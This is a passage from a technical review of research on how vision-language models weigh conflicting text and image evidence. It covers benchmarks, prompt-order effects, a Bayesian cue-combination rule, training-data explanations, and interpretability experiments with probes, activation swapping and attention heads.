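**Size.** Larger models usually resist false text better. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio falls from 86% to 74% to 68% as the language model grows from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters. In ConText-VQA, InternVL-3 models with one, two and eight billion parameters ended at 26%, 44% and 50% after four rounds. The gains shrink with size in both families. Increasing Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its V-FAT accuracy by only 7 to 9 points.

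A model's accuracy on ordinary questions does not reliably predict how well it resists persuasion. Before any persuasion, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 86.4%. After four rounds of persuasion on the filtered questions, Qwen's accuracy had fallen to 18% and GPT-4o's to 67%.

It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. In V-FAT, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2 to 3 points lower than the standard version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra steps to justify the false prompt, but such a small gap between one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

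**Relevance.** Text has more influence when it seems to be about the question. Deng and colleagues used a standard search method to rank passages unrelated to the image by how well their words matched each question. Text preference rose as the passages became more relevant. With the best match, Molmo-7B-D's ratio was just over 10%, far below its 59% with false descriptions, which supply an answer.

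Deng and colleagues also reported that Phi-3.5 relied on text more when the text came before the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same evidence, different judgments*, reproduced this pattern with Qwen2.5-VL-3B but then found a problem with the comparison. The original prompts put the task instructions and the warning about possible errors in the same block as the description, so moving the description moved them too.

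Li and colleagues removed the warning, put the instruction first and the question last, and changed only the order of the image and description between them. The effect reversed. On 807 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B could answer from either source alone, it gave the image's answer 14.9% of the time when the image came first and 32.6% when the image came second. To check whether the position of the instructions was responsible, they restored the original wording and warning but fixed both in place. The model again gave the image's answer more often when the image came second, though this check used only about 20 examples.

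Their main experiment, which used 480 photographs and three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Idefics3-8B and Pixtral-12B), is stronger evidence. On both sets of photographs, every model followed the image more often when it came after the false description, by 12 to 28 percentage points. On one set, Idefics3 followed the image 67% of the time when the image came first and 95% when it came second. The order made little difference when the text was unrelated to the image. Explicitly instructing the models to prioritize the image did not remove the effect of order.

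A text preference measured with one fixed layout therefore partly reflects that layout. Order doesn't explain the whole preference, though. On the harder set of photographs, Pixtral answered 91.5% of questions correctly from the image alone but only 35.6% when the false description was added, even in the order that favoured the image.

### Models that favour the image

Deng and colleagues describe a "blind faith in text", in which models favor the text when it contradicts the image. Other researchers have found models that favor the image, partly because they asked different questions. Hua and colleagues asked about captions as well as images, and when the question was about the caption, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the picture instead. This habit would look like robustness in a test with questions only about images.

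The other two models in that study had no consistent preference. On two of the five datasets, LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption when asked about the image. Qwen2.5-VL did the same on the two CIFAR datasets, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. On the other three, it was about equally accurate whether asked about the image or the caption.

Larger models mostly answer from the requested source when the text is a caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven open models with full-sentence captions and averaged the results over both orders of image and caption where a model allowed it. Their score is the share of answers from the requested source minus the share from the wrong one, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that ignores the request scores 0. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. InstructBLIP-7B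 scored below 0, perhaps because its design always places the image first. The captions had little to do with the pictures, so the high scores don't show that models can keep track of the sources when a caption and an image differ in only one detail.

Those questions specify a source, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues told models to use both the image and the text, and found that a single model's preference could change completely with the task. A positive bias score means the model followed the image more often than the text.

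| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Are two points in a network connected? | +52 | +38 |
| What are the roots of this polynomial? | +42 | −29 |
| Science questions | +19 | −44 |
| Is a spatial statement about a photograph true? | +7 | −74 |
| Is this function convex? | −65 | −40 |

These scores are from the study's first version, from April 2025. In the version published that November, the strongest preference for text among the five models was −85 instead of −74.

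The models' preference for text or image also shifted as problems got harder. For networks with few connections, models tended to follow the table of connections, but for networks with 32 or more, most followed only the drawing. For polynomials, they followed the formula when it was linear and increasingly followed the plot from degree two upwards. The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On convexity, the two Qwen models showed no clear trend, and on hard science questions, many answers were wrong even when text and image agreed.

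Part of the explanation is that one source was sometimes easier to use than the other. The plots of polynomials had the roots highlighted in red, so GPT-4o found them 99% of the time from the plot, compared with 35% from the formula, and had good reason to favor the plot. But GPT-4o judged convexity almost equally well from the plot (92.5%) and from the formula (94.1%), and still followed the formula far more often, which its accuracy with each source alone can't explain. The next section covers how models weigh the reliability of the two sources.

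CLASH suggests that newer models may choose the image's answer over the caption's more often than older ones do. Its multiple-choice questions offer the image's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer and an option saying that the image and caption conflict. Popordanoska and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B chose the image's answer 45% of the time and the caption's 42%. The figures were 71% and 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 77% and 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Two older models, InternVL 1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, chose the caption's answer more often than the image's.

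Models that also process sound show the clearest preference for images. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten such models a sentence, a picture and a recording that each pointed to a different subject, for example an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument. They asked which option best described what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten models chose the picture's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 72% of the time and the sentence's answer 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the sentence's answer 52% of the time. With the recording removed, all ten favoured the picture.

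Yan and colleagues present this as a shift away from the text dominance of earlier vision-language models. The evidence for a shift is weak, because all ten models in the comparison take audio and the test differs from earlier ones. The text was a bare statement, such as "the bird is squawking", that wasn't presented as a description of the picture. If asked what a picture and an unrelated short sentence are "mainly about", a person might well choose the picture too, and an older model might have done the same.

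### How often models report the contradiction

A model that detects a contradiction could report it instead of choosing between the image and the caption. In the open-ended version of CLASH, which gives no hint of a conflict, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the conflict 92% of the time and GPT-5 81%. Smaller proprietary models did much worse, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at 21%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 20%, and LLaVA-1.5 never reported a conflict.

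Giving models the option to answer "conflicting information" did not generally help. GPT-5 improved to 87%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro slipped to 88% and Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 7%. InstructBLIP chose the option 64% of the time, far more than any other open model, but that may reflect a bias towards the option rather than skill. Larger models did not always choose it more often. Qwen3-VL-30B did so 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

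GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97 to 99% of contradictions about animals but about 78% of those about household items, the hardest category of object for both. Among attributes, all four models that Popordanoska and colleagues examined closely had the most trouble with environmental conditions and less with colours. The two leading models differed on numbers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro detecting 86% of the false ones and GPT-5 detecting 76%.

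Asking models to report any mismatch between text and image has had limited success. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried this on sets in which half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored between 68% and 87% on the five tasks. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 76% on the photographs but only 50% to 53% on the three mathematical tasks. It did not do well on those tasks, except convexity, even when text and image agreed, so in some cases it may not have extracted enough from either source to compare them.

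### Results on models released in 2026

Deng and colleagues, ConText-VQA, V-FAT and CLASH all tested models from 2025 or earlier. A few studies have since tested models released in 2026 and found some of the same results.

The preference for images is one of them, as the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. The effect of order is another, though the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one passage as text and a different one as a picture, both contradicting what the model had answered from memory. They measured preference on a scale from −100, where the model follows only the text, to +100, where it follows only the picture. On one dataset, GPT-5.4 scored +2 when the picture came first and +63 when it came second. On the other, order hardly mattered, with scores of +4 and +7.

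The test covered thirteen models, many of them older. When the order changed, eight switched which source they favoured on the first dataset, and six did so on the second. The pictures in this test contain only written passages, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

Misleading words inside a photograph also still affect models' answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SIGNPOST-Bench* that false place names on signs moved the location guesses of all 20 models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

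None of these three studies measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone adds a false description to a photograph. *Beyond Modality Preference* (November 2026) reports that contradictory text substantially changed the answers of every model it covers, but Qwen3, the model it examines most closely, belongs to a family from 2025. The findings on the size of the accuracy loss, how often models report contradictions, and the effects of a persuasive user, instructions, model size, relevance and difficulty therefore come from tests of models from 2024 and 2025.

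The best models of 2025 give some reason to expect smaller losses in later models. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95% of the multiple-choice questions at V-FAT's third level correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified about nine in ten of the contradictions in CLASH. But the cheaper models of the same year give reason for caution, since Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 27% of its correct answers after one persuasive message.

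## How models weigh text against image

A model may follow the text over the image because the text is clearer or because it gives text more weight. Counting its answers can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can measuring its accuracy with each source alone, because accuracy doesn't show how confident each source makes the model. On convexity, for example, single-source accuracy failed to explain GPT-4o's preference for formulas over plots.

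Deng and colleagues found an early sign that a model's certainty affects which source it follows. They sorted questions by how confidently a model answered from the text alone and from the image alone. When a model was confident with one source and unsure with the other, it tended to follow the one it was confident with. When it was unsure with both, it often gave an answer that matched neither.

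Psychologists studying human perception also began by explaining conflicts between the senses as one sense dominating, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. But when later experiments blurred what people saw, the dominant sense changed. This led to the explanation that people combine information from both senses and give more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In October 2026, Barua and colleagues tested whether a version of this account also describes vision-language models.

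### The cue-combination rule

Their rule predicts the log-odds between the text's answer and the image's answer when the model has both sources:

log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

As before, positive numbers favour the text's answer, so the image evidence is normally negative.

To measure the terms, Barua and colleagues ask the same question in four versions and record the log-odds of the same two answers each time. In the example of the sky that is grey in the passage and blue in the photograph:

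- The question alone gives the prior.
- The question with the passage, minus the prior, gives the text evidence.
- The question with the photograph, minus the prior, gives the image evidence.
- The question with both gives the preference that the rule has to predict.

If the question alone gives log-odds of −0.5, because skies are usually blue, and adding the passage raises them to +3.5, the text evidence is +4. The researchers find the two weights by fitting the rule to data, with a separate pair for each model and dataset.

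The rule follows from Bayes' theorem and two assumptions. If t is the passage, v the image, A the text's answer and B the image's answer, the theorem gives

log [P(A | t, v) / P(B | t, v)] = log [P(t, v | A) / P(t, v | B)] + log [P(A) / P(B)]

The last term is the prior. The term before it measures how much better the passage and image together fit one answer than the other.

The first assumption is that the model treats the passage and the image as independent clues once the answer is fixed, so that P(t, v | A) = P(t | A) × P(v | A). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits the evidence into a part for the text and a part for the image. The assumption concerns only how the model treats its sources, so it can hold even when the sources are not independent. Real captions and images often aren't, since a murky photograph can mislead both the model and the person who wrote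 the caption.

The second assumption is that the model multiplies each source's evidence by a fixed weight. For an ideal observer, both weights would be 1, because each source would count as much when combined with the other as it does alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has no prior preference, a text weight of 0.6 and an image weight of 1.0. If the text evidence is +4 and the image evidence is −2, the log-odds for the text's answer are 0.6 × 4 − 1.0 × 2 = +0.4, a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. The model chooses the text's answer more often than not, although it gives the image more weight. The table shows what happens when either source becomes weaker.

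| Case | Text evidence | Image evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | +4 | −2 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Text weakened | +2 | −2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Image weakened | +4 | −1 | +1.4 | 80% |
| Both weakened | +2 | −1 | +0.2 | 55% |

With these weights, the sources balance when the text evidence is about 1.7 times as strong as the image evidence (1/0.6).

The percentages assume that the model picks between the two answers in proportion to their probabilities. Many tests instead have the model always give its most probable answer. In those tests, the model would follow the text every time in the first case and never in the second, so a small change in evidence could look like a complete change of preference.

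### Testing the rule

Barua and colleagues used 2,765 conflicts. For 2,000 of them, they took the questions and false passages from Deng and colleagues' work on documents and photographs. The other 765 use images of real-world scenes such as traffic lights, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages. The four models were all open: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

The researchers fitted the weights on the 11 of the 36 combinations of blur and scrambled text in which at most one source was degraded. They then tested the rule on the other 25, in which both were degraded, using conflicts they had also kept out of the fitting.

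The predictions accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in log-odds for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3 (an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 and 0.69). The rule also did better than two simpler ones:

- **Follow the more confident source.** In the worked example, this rule ignores the image and predicts log-odds of +4, or a 98% chance of the text's answer. Its R² was 0.45 to 0.61.
- **Add the evidence at full weight.** This is the ideal observer, which predicts +2, or 88%. Its R² was 0.48 to 0.72.

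The failure of the first rule suggests that models blend the two sources rather than switch to the clearer one. More complicated rules hardly improved the fit. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence raised R² by at most 0.001, and giving the prior its own weight and adding a constant raised it by at most 0.017. A random forest, which can pick up almost any pattern, gained at most 0.015 in a separate comparison. These small gains suggest that the models don't combine the sources in a more intricate way.

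The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it, and rewrote the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported their answer less and less. For example, they changed a sentence that named a ski brand to mention only "partial lettering", and then to mention no brand. The old weights predicted preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data.

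Researchers measure a model's log-odds without having it write anything, so the score can differ from the answer a user would get. Barua and colleagues also let models reason and then choose between the answers. They excluded the 20 to 25% of cases in which the choice depended on how the options were labeled. In the remaining cases, the choice matched the sign of the log-odds 75 to 82% of the time. A mismatch in up to a quarter of cases is a lot, although agreement was better when the log-odds were far from zero.

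The weights may also depend on whether the image or the text comes first in the prompt. Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Barua and colleagues also tested, followed the image less often when it came before the text than when it came after. Fitting the rule with the passage first would probably give the image a larger weight.

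### Why text often wins

On undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image across all models and datasets. The ranges in the table cover the three datasets, and a ratio above 1 means the text supplied more evidence.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4–2.7 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4–2.9 | 0.56–0.68 |
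| Gemma3-4B | 1.4–3.8 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9–3.1 | 0.56–0.65 |

Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave the image more weight than the text on all three datasets. Gemma3 followed the text more than they did, but it weighted the two nearly equally on two of the datasets. Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger text evidence, which a model's weighting of text and image can amplify or offset.

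The text evidence was predictably strong, since the passages state the wrong answer outright, while a model has to work out the image's answer from pixels. The image evidence was sometimes weak or supported a different answer. The models favoured the answer the image was meant to support on 69 to 91% of items when given only the image, compared with 92 to 96% for the text's answer when given only the text. So in some cases where a model seemed to trust the text over the image, it had misread the image or the image was ambiguous.

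The rule can also explain why one model seems to favor different sources on different tasks. Qwen3.5 leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. Its relative weights were almost the same on both, but the text's advantage in evidence roughly doubled, from 1.4 on documents to 2.9 on scenes. The shifts that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found on harder math problems could have the same cause, but testing this would require measuring the evidence at each level of difficulty. GPT-4o's results on convexity also can't be explained without such measurements, because the formula may have produced higher confidence than the plot did, or the model may give formulas more weight.

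Larger models tended to give text less relative weight. The ratio for Gemma3 fell to between 0.80 and 0.90 in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL weighted text and image almost equally. This may partly explain why larger models resist false text better. Qwen3.5 showed no such change between 4 and 9 billion parameters.

Smaller differences between weights deserve some caution because they can depend on how the rule is fitted. When the researchers fitted it to averages over many items instead of individual ones, Gemma3's ratio on real-world scenes fell from 1.27, a preference for text, to 0.95, a slight preference for the image. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V favored the image under both methods.

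This does not make it safe to follow the text, because "evidence" here means how far a source moves the model, not how likely the source is to be true. A flat false statement can move a model a long way whether it comes from a careful editor or an anonymous web page. The rule has no separate term for the source's trustworthiness. The weights might reflect it, but Barua and colleagues did not vary who supplied the passage.

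### Other evidence on reliability

A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had reached a similar view by measuring uncertainty. They used entropy, which is zero when a model is sure of one answer and grows as its probabilities spread over more answers. If H_text is the entropy with only the text and H_image the entropy with only the image, then

relative uncertainty = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

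The result ranges from −2, when only the image leaves the model unsure, to +2, when only the text does. For example, entropies of 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image give −1.

Researchers paired pictures of coloured shapes with false descriptions and varied the uncertainty of each. They made the pictures harder by shrinking the shape, covering part of it or adding other shapes. The descriptions ranged from a plain statement that the square is blue to one that gives it the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. All six models they tested became steadily less likely to follow the text as it became more uncertain relative to the image.

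Zhang and colleagues measure a model's underlying preference by its balance point, the level of relative uncertainty at which it follows the text and the image equally often. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, so they followed the text as often as the image only when the text was clearly easier. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text.

Balance points can rank models' preference for images differently than a simple count of answers does. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower balance point than Qwen2-VL, so it was more likely to follow an image when the text was easier. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often, but the image was also the easier source for it on more of the items. The text preference ratio has the same weakness as a simple count, because it mixes a model's preference with its skill at reading each source.

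Zhang and colleagues call the steady decline a universal law, which is a strong claim to base on six models from two families. The results for Gemma3 and GLM-4.6V make the claim more plausible. Entropy is also less informative than log-odds, because it measures how uncertain a model's prediction is but not which answers the probability is split between.

The exact form of the rule is less secure than the general tendency. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths from text, from a picture and from both. The text and picture agreed, so this was a test of combining sources and not of resolving a conflict. An ideal observer with independent errors would weight each source by the inverse of its variance:

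text weight = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

If the text estimates have a variance of 1 and the image estimates have a variance of 4, the text should get a weight of 0.8.

When the researchers blurred the picture in the line task, many of the models correctly gave it less weight. In a different task, estimating distances through a maze, GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect from the text alone but gave too much weight to the much less accurate picture. Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the ideal weighted average, and a non-linear rule described its answers better than any weighted average did. A fixed pair of weights is therefore a good approximation for the conflicts that Barua and colleagues studied, but not for every model and task.

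### Images that defy the prior

An unusual image shown without false text conflicts only with the model's prior. Barua and colleagues' method can't test the rule on such cases because it defines image evidence as the log-odds with the image minus the prior, so adding the prior back always gives the observed result. Testing the rule would require a measure of image evidence that doesn't come from the model's answer.

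Vankadaru and DuTell (November 2026) used the amount of blur or noise they had added. They fitted this formula to images such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (prior strength) + c

For a blur of σ pixels, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²). Prior strength is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the image, compared with its average over all items.

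LLaVA-1.5 favoured the image's answer for 73% of the undamaged images, and its fitted values were a = 0.31 and b = 0.22. A blur of 4 pixels lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × log 17, or 0.88, which would reduce this share to about 53%. A prior two units stronger than average lowers the log-odds by another 0.44, which would reduce the share to about 42%.

Image clarity and prior strength both had a reliable effect in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma-3, the effect of the prior was too small to distinguish from zero. The two effects were additive, as in the rule for text and images. In the fits where blur was applied at the size the model receives, the strongest blur reduced the image's influence by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

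The effect of clarity also appeared in three recent proprietary models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). The role of the prior is harder to judge in these models because Vankadaru and DuTell used prior strengths measured on the open models.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, found further evidence that the prior affects models' answers. They showed five models pictures and asked them to fill a blank in a sentence about each one. For example, the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach" went with a picture of women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. The more strongly a model preferred a wrong word without the picture, the more often it answered wrongly with the picture.

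In the study by Vankadaru and DuTell, clarity and prior strength both had real effects, but together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items. Given one case where the model followed the image and one where it followed its prior, the formula correctly told them apart 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This seems to conflict with the 69 to 86% that Barua and colleagues explained. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one study predicted a graded score and the other predicted a win or a loss, which is harder. The larger difference is probably in how they measured the image. Barua and colleagues measured what each image contributed by asking the model about it. Vankadaru and DuTell treated equally blurred images as equally clear, although a large eagle is easier to recognize after blurring than a small one.

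The additive rule can therefore predict a model's preference on a particular item only if someone has first asked the model about each source separately. Otherwise, it describes only averages. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a system could flag questions on which the prior is likely to override the image. At the accuracy they report, a flag based on blur and prior strength alone would miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

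### The training-data explanation

The cue-combination rule describes how much weight a model gives to text and to images, but does not explain why. Deng and colleagues propose that models favour text because they learn from far more text-only data than multimodal data (examples that combine text and images). They support this with a theorem about a simplified training process.

Let N be the number of text-only examples and M the number of multimodal ones. Loss is a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected losses after training satisfy

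loss on text-only data ≤ E_text + M/(N + M) × D + S

loss on multimodal data ≤ E_multi + N/(N + M) × D + S

E_text and E_multi are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of data. D is the largest gap between its losses on the two kinds across all allowed parameter settings. S shrinks as the total amount of data grows.

If there are nine text-only examples for every multimodal one, the D term is 0.1 × D for text-only data and 0.9 × D for multimodal data, so the guarantee for multimodal data is much looser. Deng and colleagues infer that the model may do worse on multimodal data and so come to favour text.

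The theorem assumes that the examples of each kind are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the data at once. It also assumes limits on the size of the model's weights and on how sharply its activation function and loss can change, and treats the model's output as a single number. In practice, models usually train on text first and images later, so the order of the data may matter as well as the amounts.

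Even if all the assumptions held, the conclusion about text preference would not follow, because the theorem gives only upper bounds. A higher bound on the multimodal loss doesn't mean that the loss itself is higher. D can also be so large that the bound barely constrains the loss.

A more serious problem is that the theorem is about average loss on two kinds of training data, not how a model chooses between sources. A photograph with a false caption is itself a multimodal input. A model that does badly on multimodal inputs might misread the image, misread the caption or combine them poorly, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will favor the caption. Deng and colleagues are careful to write only that the tendency "may arise" from the imbalance.

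Newer models also behave in ways this explanation doesn't predict. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V give images more weight than text, and most of the models that Yan and colleagues tested chose the picture's answer over the sentence's. If a surplus of text in training were enough to produce a preference for text, models built on pretrained language models should generally share that preference. The surplus could still push models towards text while something else in their training pushes them more strongly towards images.

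One possible explanation for a model's preference between text and image is the content of its training data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, compared 20 open models on 2,000 conflicts between an image and a passage. All the models had a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, but their preferences differed widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in 13.4% of the cases where it followed either source consistently, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 tended to favour the image. The shared three-part design therefore can't explain the preference by itself.

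They then trained three of the models further on examples with conflicting sources, each time rewarding the model for using the source it had tended to neglect. The more such examples they included, the further the preference moved. This shows that training can change a preference, and that the kind of example matters as well as the ratio of text to images. To find out what caused the original preference, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text-only and multimodal data and measure how each weighs the two sources, which neither study did.

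## Where inside the model the image loses

Suppose a model gets a picture of a blue banana and answers that it is yellow. The vision encoder may have failed to pass on the colour, or the language model may have received the colour but followed its prior that bananas are yellow. A better encoder would fix only the first problem. The answer alone doesn't show which one occurred, so researchers have measured and altered the vectors inside models.

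### Three ways to look inside

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, 28 to 80 in the models discussed here. At each layer it has one vector for each token, including the image tokens, and the next layer updates these vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. The score for "blue" minus the score for "yellow" is the log-odds between the two answers.

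Researchers can apply the same conversion earlier, for example after layer 15, to get the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layer "blue" overtakes "yellow", if it ever does.

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a property such as colour from the model's internal vectors. If the probe works on new examples, the vectors contain that information, though the model may not use it.

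Activation swapping tests what information the model uses. The researchers run the model once with the blue banana and once with a yellow one, copy some vectors from the second run into the first at a chosen layer, and let the first run finish. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on something in the vectors that were replaced.

### The colour is there even when the answer is wrong

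*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. It used all three methods on nine of them and all but activation swapping on the tenth, BLIP-2. The main test used 493 pictures of recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. The image's answer finished ahead of the prior's on 58% of these pictures in the worst model, InternVL2-8B, and on 96% in the best two.

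The probes could detect the colour early, scoring above 0.86 in every model a tenth of the way through the layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the middle layers they scored above 0.99. Their confidence was about the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used a second measure of how strongly a model encodes the colour, the distance between its internal vectors for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. If the model answered "yellow" because it had encoded the blue only weakly, this distance should be much smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. In eight of the ten models, the average distances for right and wrong answers were within 10% of each other. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the distance was larger for wrong answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the main exception, with distances 20% larger for right answers, so weak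 encoding may explain some of its errors.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the seven smaller models with each other. A model's success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final gap between the two answers' scores, but only 0.198 with the distance measure. The first correlation is weak evidence because the researchers counted an answer as a success when the image's answer had the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap will almost inevitably succeed more often. The second is also weak evidence because typical distances ranged from about 4 in one model to 179 in another, and vectors in different models needn't be on the same scale. The comparisons within each model are better evidence that the colour was usually present when the answer was wrong.

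That conclusion may not extend to finer details. The encoder may not capture a bird's third leg as reliably as the colour of a whole object, which is easy to pick up. In image-only tests by Barua and colleagues, models also appeared to misread some images.

### When the evidence reaches the answer

To test what the answer depends on, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied vectors from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. Replacing the vectors of every token switched 60 to 84% of answers from the one matching the image to the one matching the prior. Replacing only the last token's vector, a common method in research on text-only models, switched 0 to 1%.

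The first figure is close to guaranteed because the question is the same in both runs, so replacing every vector at one layer gives the remaining layers the same input they would have had with the yellow banana. It is also unsurprising that no answer changed in the other direction. Replacing only some of the tokens is more informative. Replacing just the image tokens changed 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing just the text tokens changed at most 2%, so the colour information was still mostly in the image tokens at the layers tested.

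Vankadaru and DuTell followed this information through the whole network in eleven models, using the odd images described earlier, such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They ran each model on a grey version of each image, which usually weakens the evidence for the image's answer, and copied the resulting vectors into the run with the original. They replaced the vectors a few layers at a time, at either the image tokens or the last token, and measured how much of the drop in log-odds caused by the grey image each replacement reproduced. The results for LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, show the evidence moving.

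| Layers | Share of the drop from replacing image tokens | Share from replacing the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% |
| 12–15 | 95% | 12% |
| 16–19 | 77% | 37% |
| 20–23 | 28% | 65% |
| 24–27 | 7% | 86% |

The answer depended mainly on the image tokens until 53 to 74% of the way through the network, and mainly on the last token after that. The change came earliest in Llama-3.2 and latest in Fuyu.

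This probably explains why replacing the last token had so little effect on the banana pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, "blue" overtook "yellow" at 42% of depth on average, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used these crossings to choose their layers. Layers after that point can still get the colour from the image tokens, even when the last token has been replaced. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit vision-language models, but judging by the table, it seems to work if applied late enough.

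Depth may also explain a difference that the paper attributes to architecture and size. Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the full effect in most models, but 70% of it in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B. Those two had the latest crossings of the nine models tested, so more of the colour information may already have left the image tokens.

Vankadaru and DuTell also checked which part of the picture supplies the evidence. Blurring only the contradicting object, such as the eagle, lowered the log-odds of the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91. Greying an equal area elsewhere lowered them by at most 0.13. When the whole image was heavily blurred, restoring the object alone raised the share of image answers by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested. Sharpening the object in an already clear image didn't help any of them, so making the object easier to recognise is unlikely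 to correct many errors on clear images.

The evidence followed a similar path through the model when the image and the prior agreed. In the nine models compared most closely, it reached the last token at about the same depth with and without a conflict. So when the prior overrides the image, it doesn't seem to be through a separate mechanism that switches on for unusual images.

### Attention heads that affect the choice

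Attention heads are small units within each layer that copy information from some tokens' vectors to others. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads in each model that added most to the image's answer at the last token. In most models, these heads lay mainly after the point where the evidence arrives. Replacing their output with its average turned 4 to 25% of the image's wins into losses in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This selection method failed in Gemma-3, but a different one found heads with an effect.

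Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found heads with the opposite role. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models often answered the second question with the colour in the picture, and answered it correctly only 18 to 56% of the time. Among pictures where a model answered both questions correctly, removing 8 to 24 heads changed 68 to 96% of the "usual colour" answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the picture.

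Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to answer from the prior. But they acknowledge that some of the heads may just respond to the word "usually", because the two questions differ in wording. When they selected heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed, removing those heads changed 2 to 41% of the answers about the picture. Answers from the image therefore depend on particular heads too, though less than answers from the prior do.

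They also excluded every picture for which a model gave the usual colour when asked about the picture. Their results show how a model answers from its prior when instructed to, which may differ from how the prior overrides the image without that instruction. Removing these heads might help a model answer correctly about the blue banana, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### What happens with false captions

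The experiments so far tested conflicts between the image and the model's prior. Hua and colleagues studied false captions by training probes on four models given mismatched pairs, such as a dog captioned as a cat. After the early layers, the probes could identify the animals in both the picture and the caption with high accuracy, whichever one the question was about. Other probes detected whether the picture and caption matched, with accuracy approaching 100% in the last layers. A model that answers "cat" can therefore still hold information about the dog and the mismatch.

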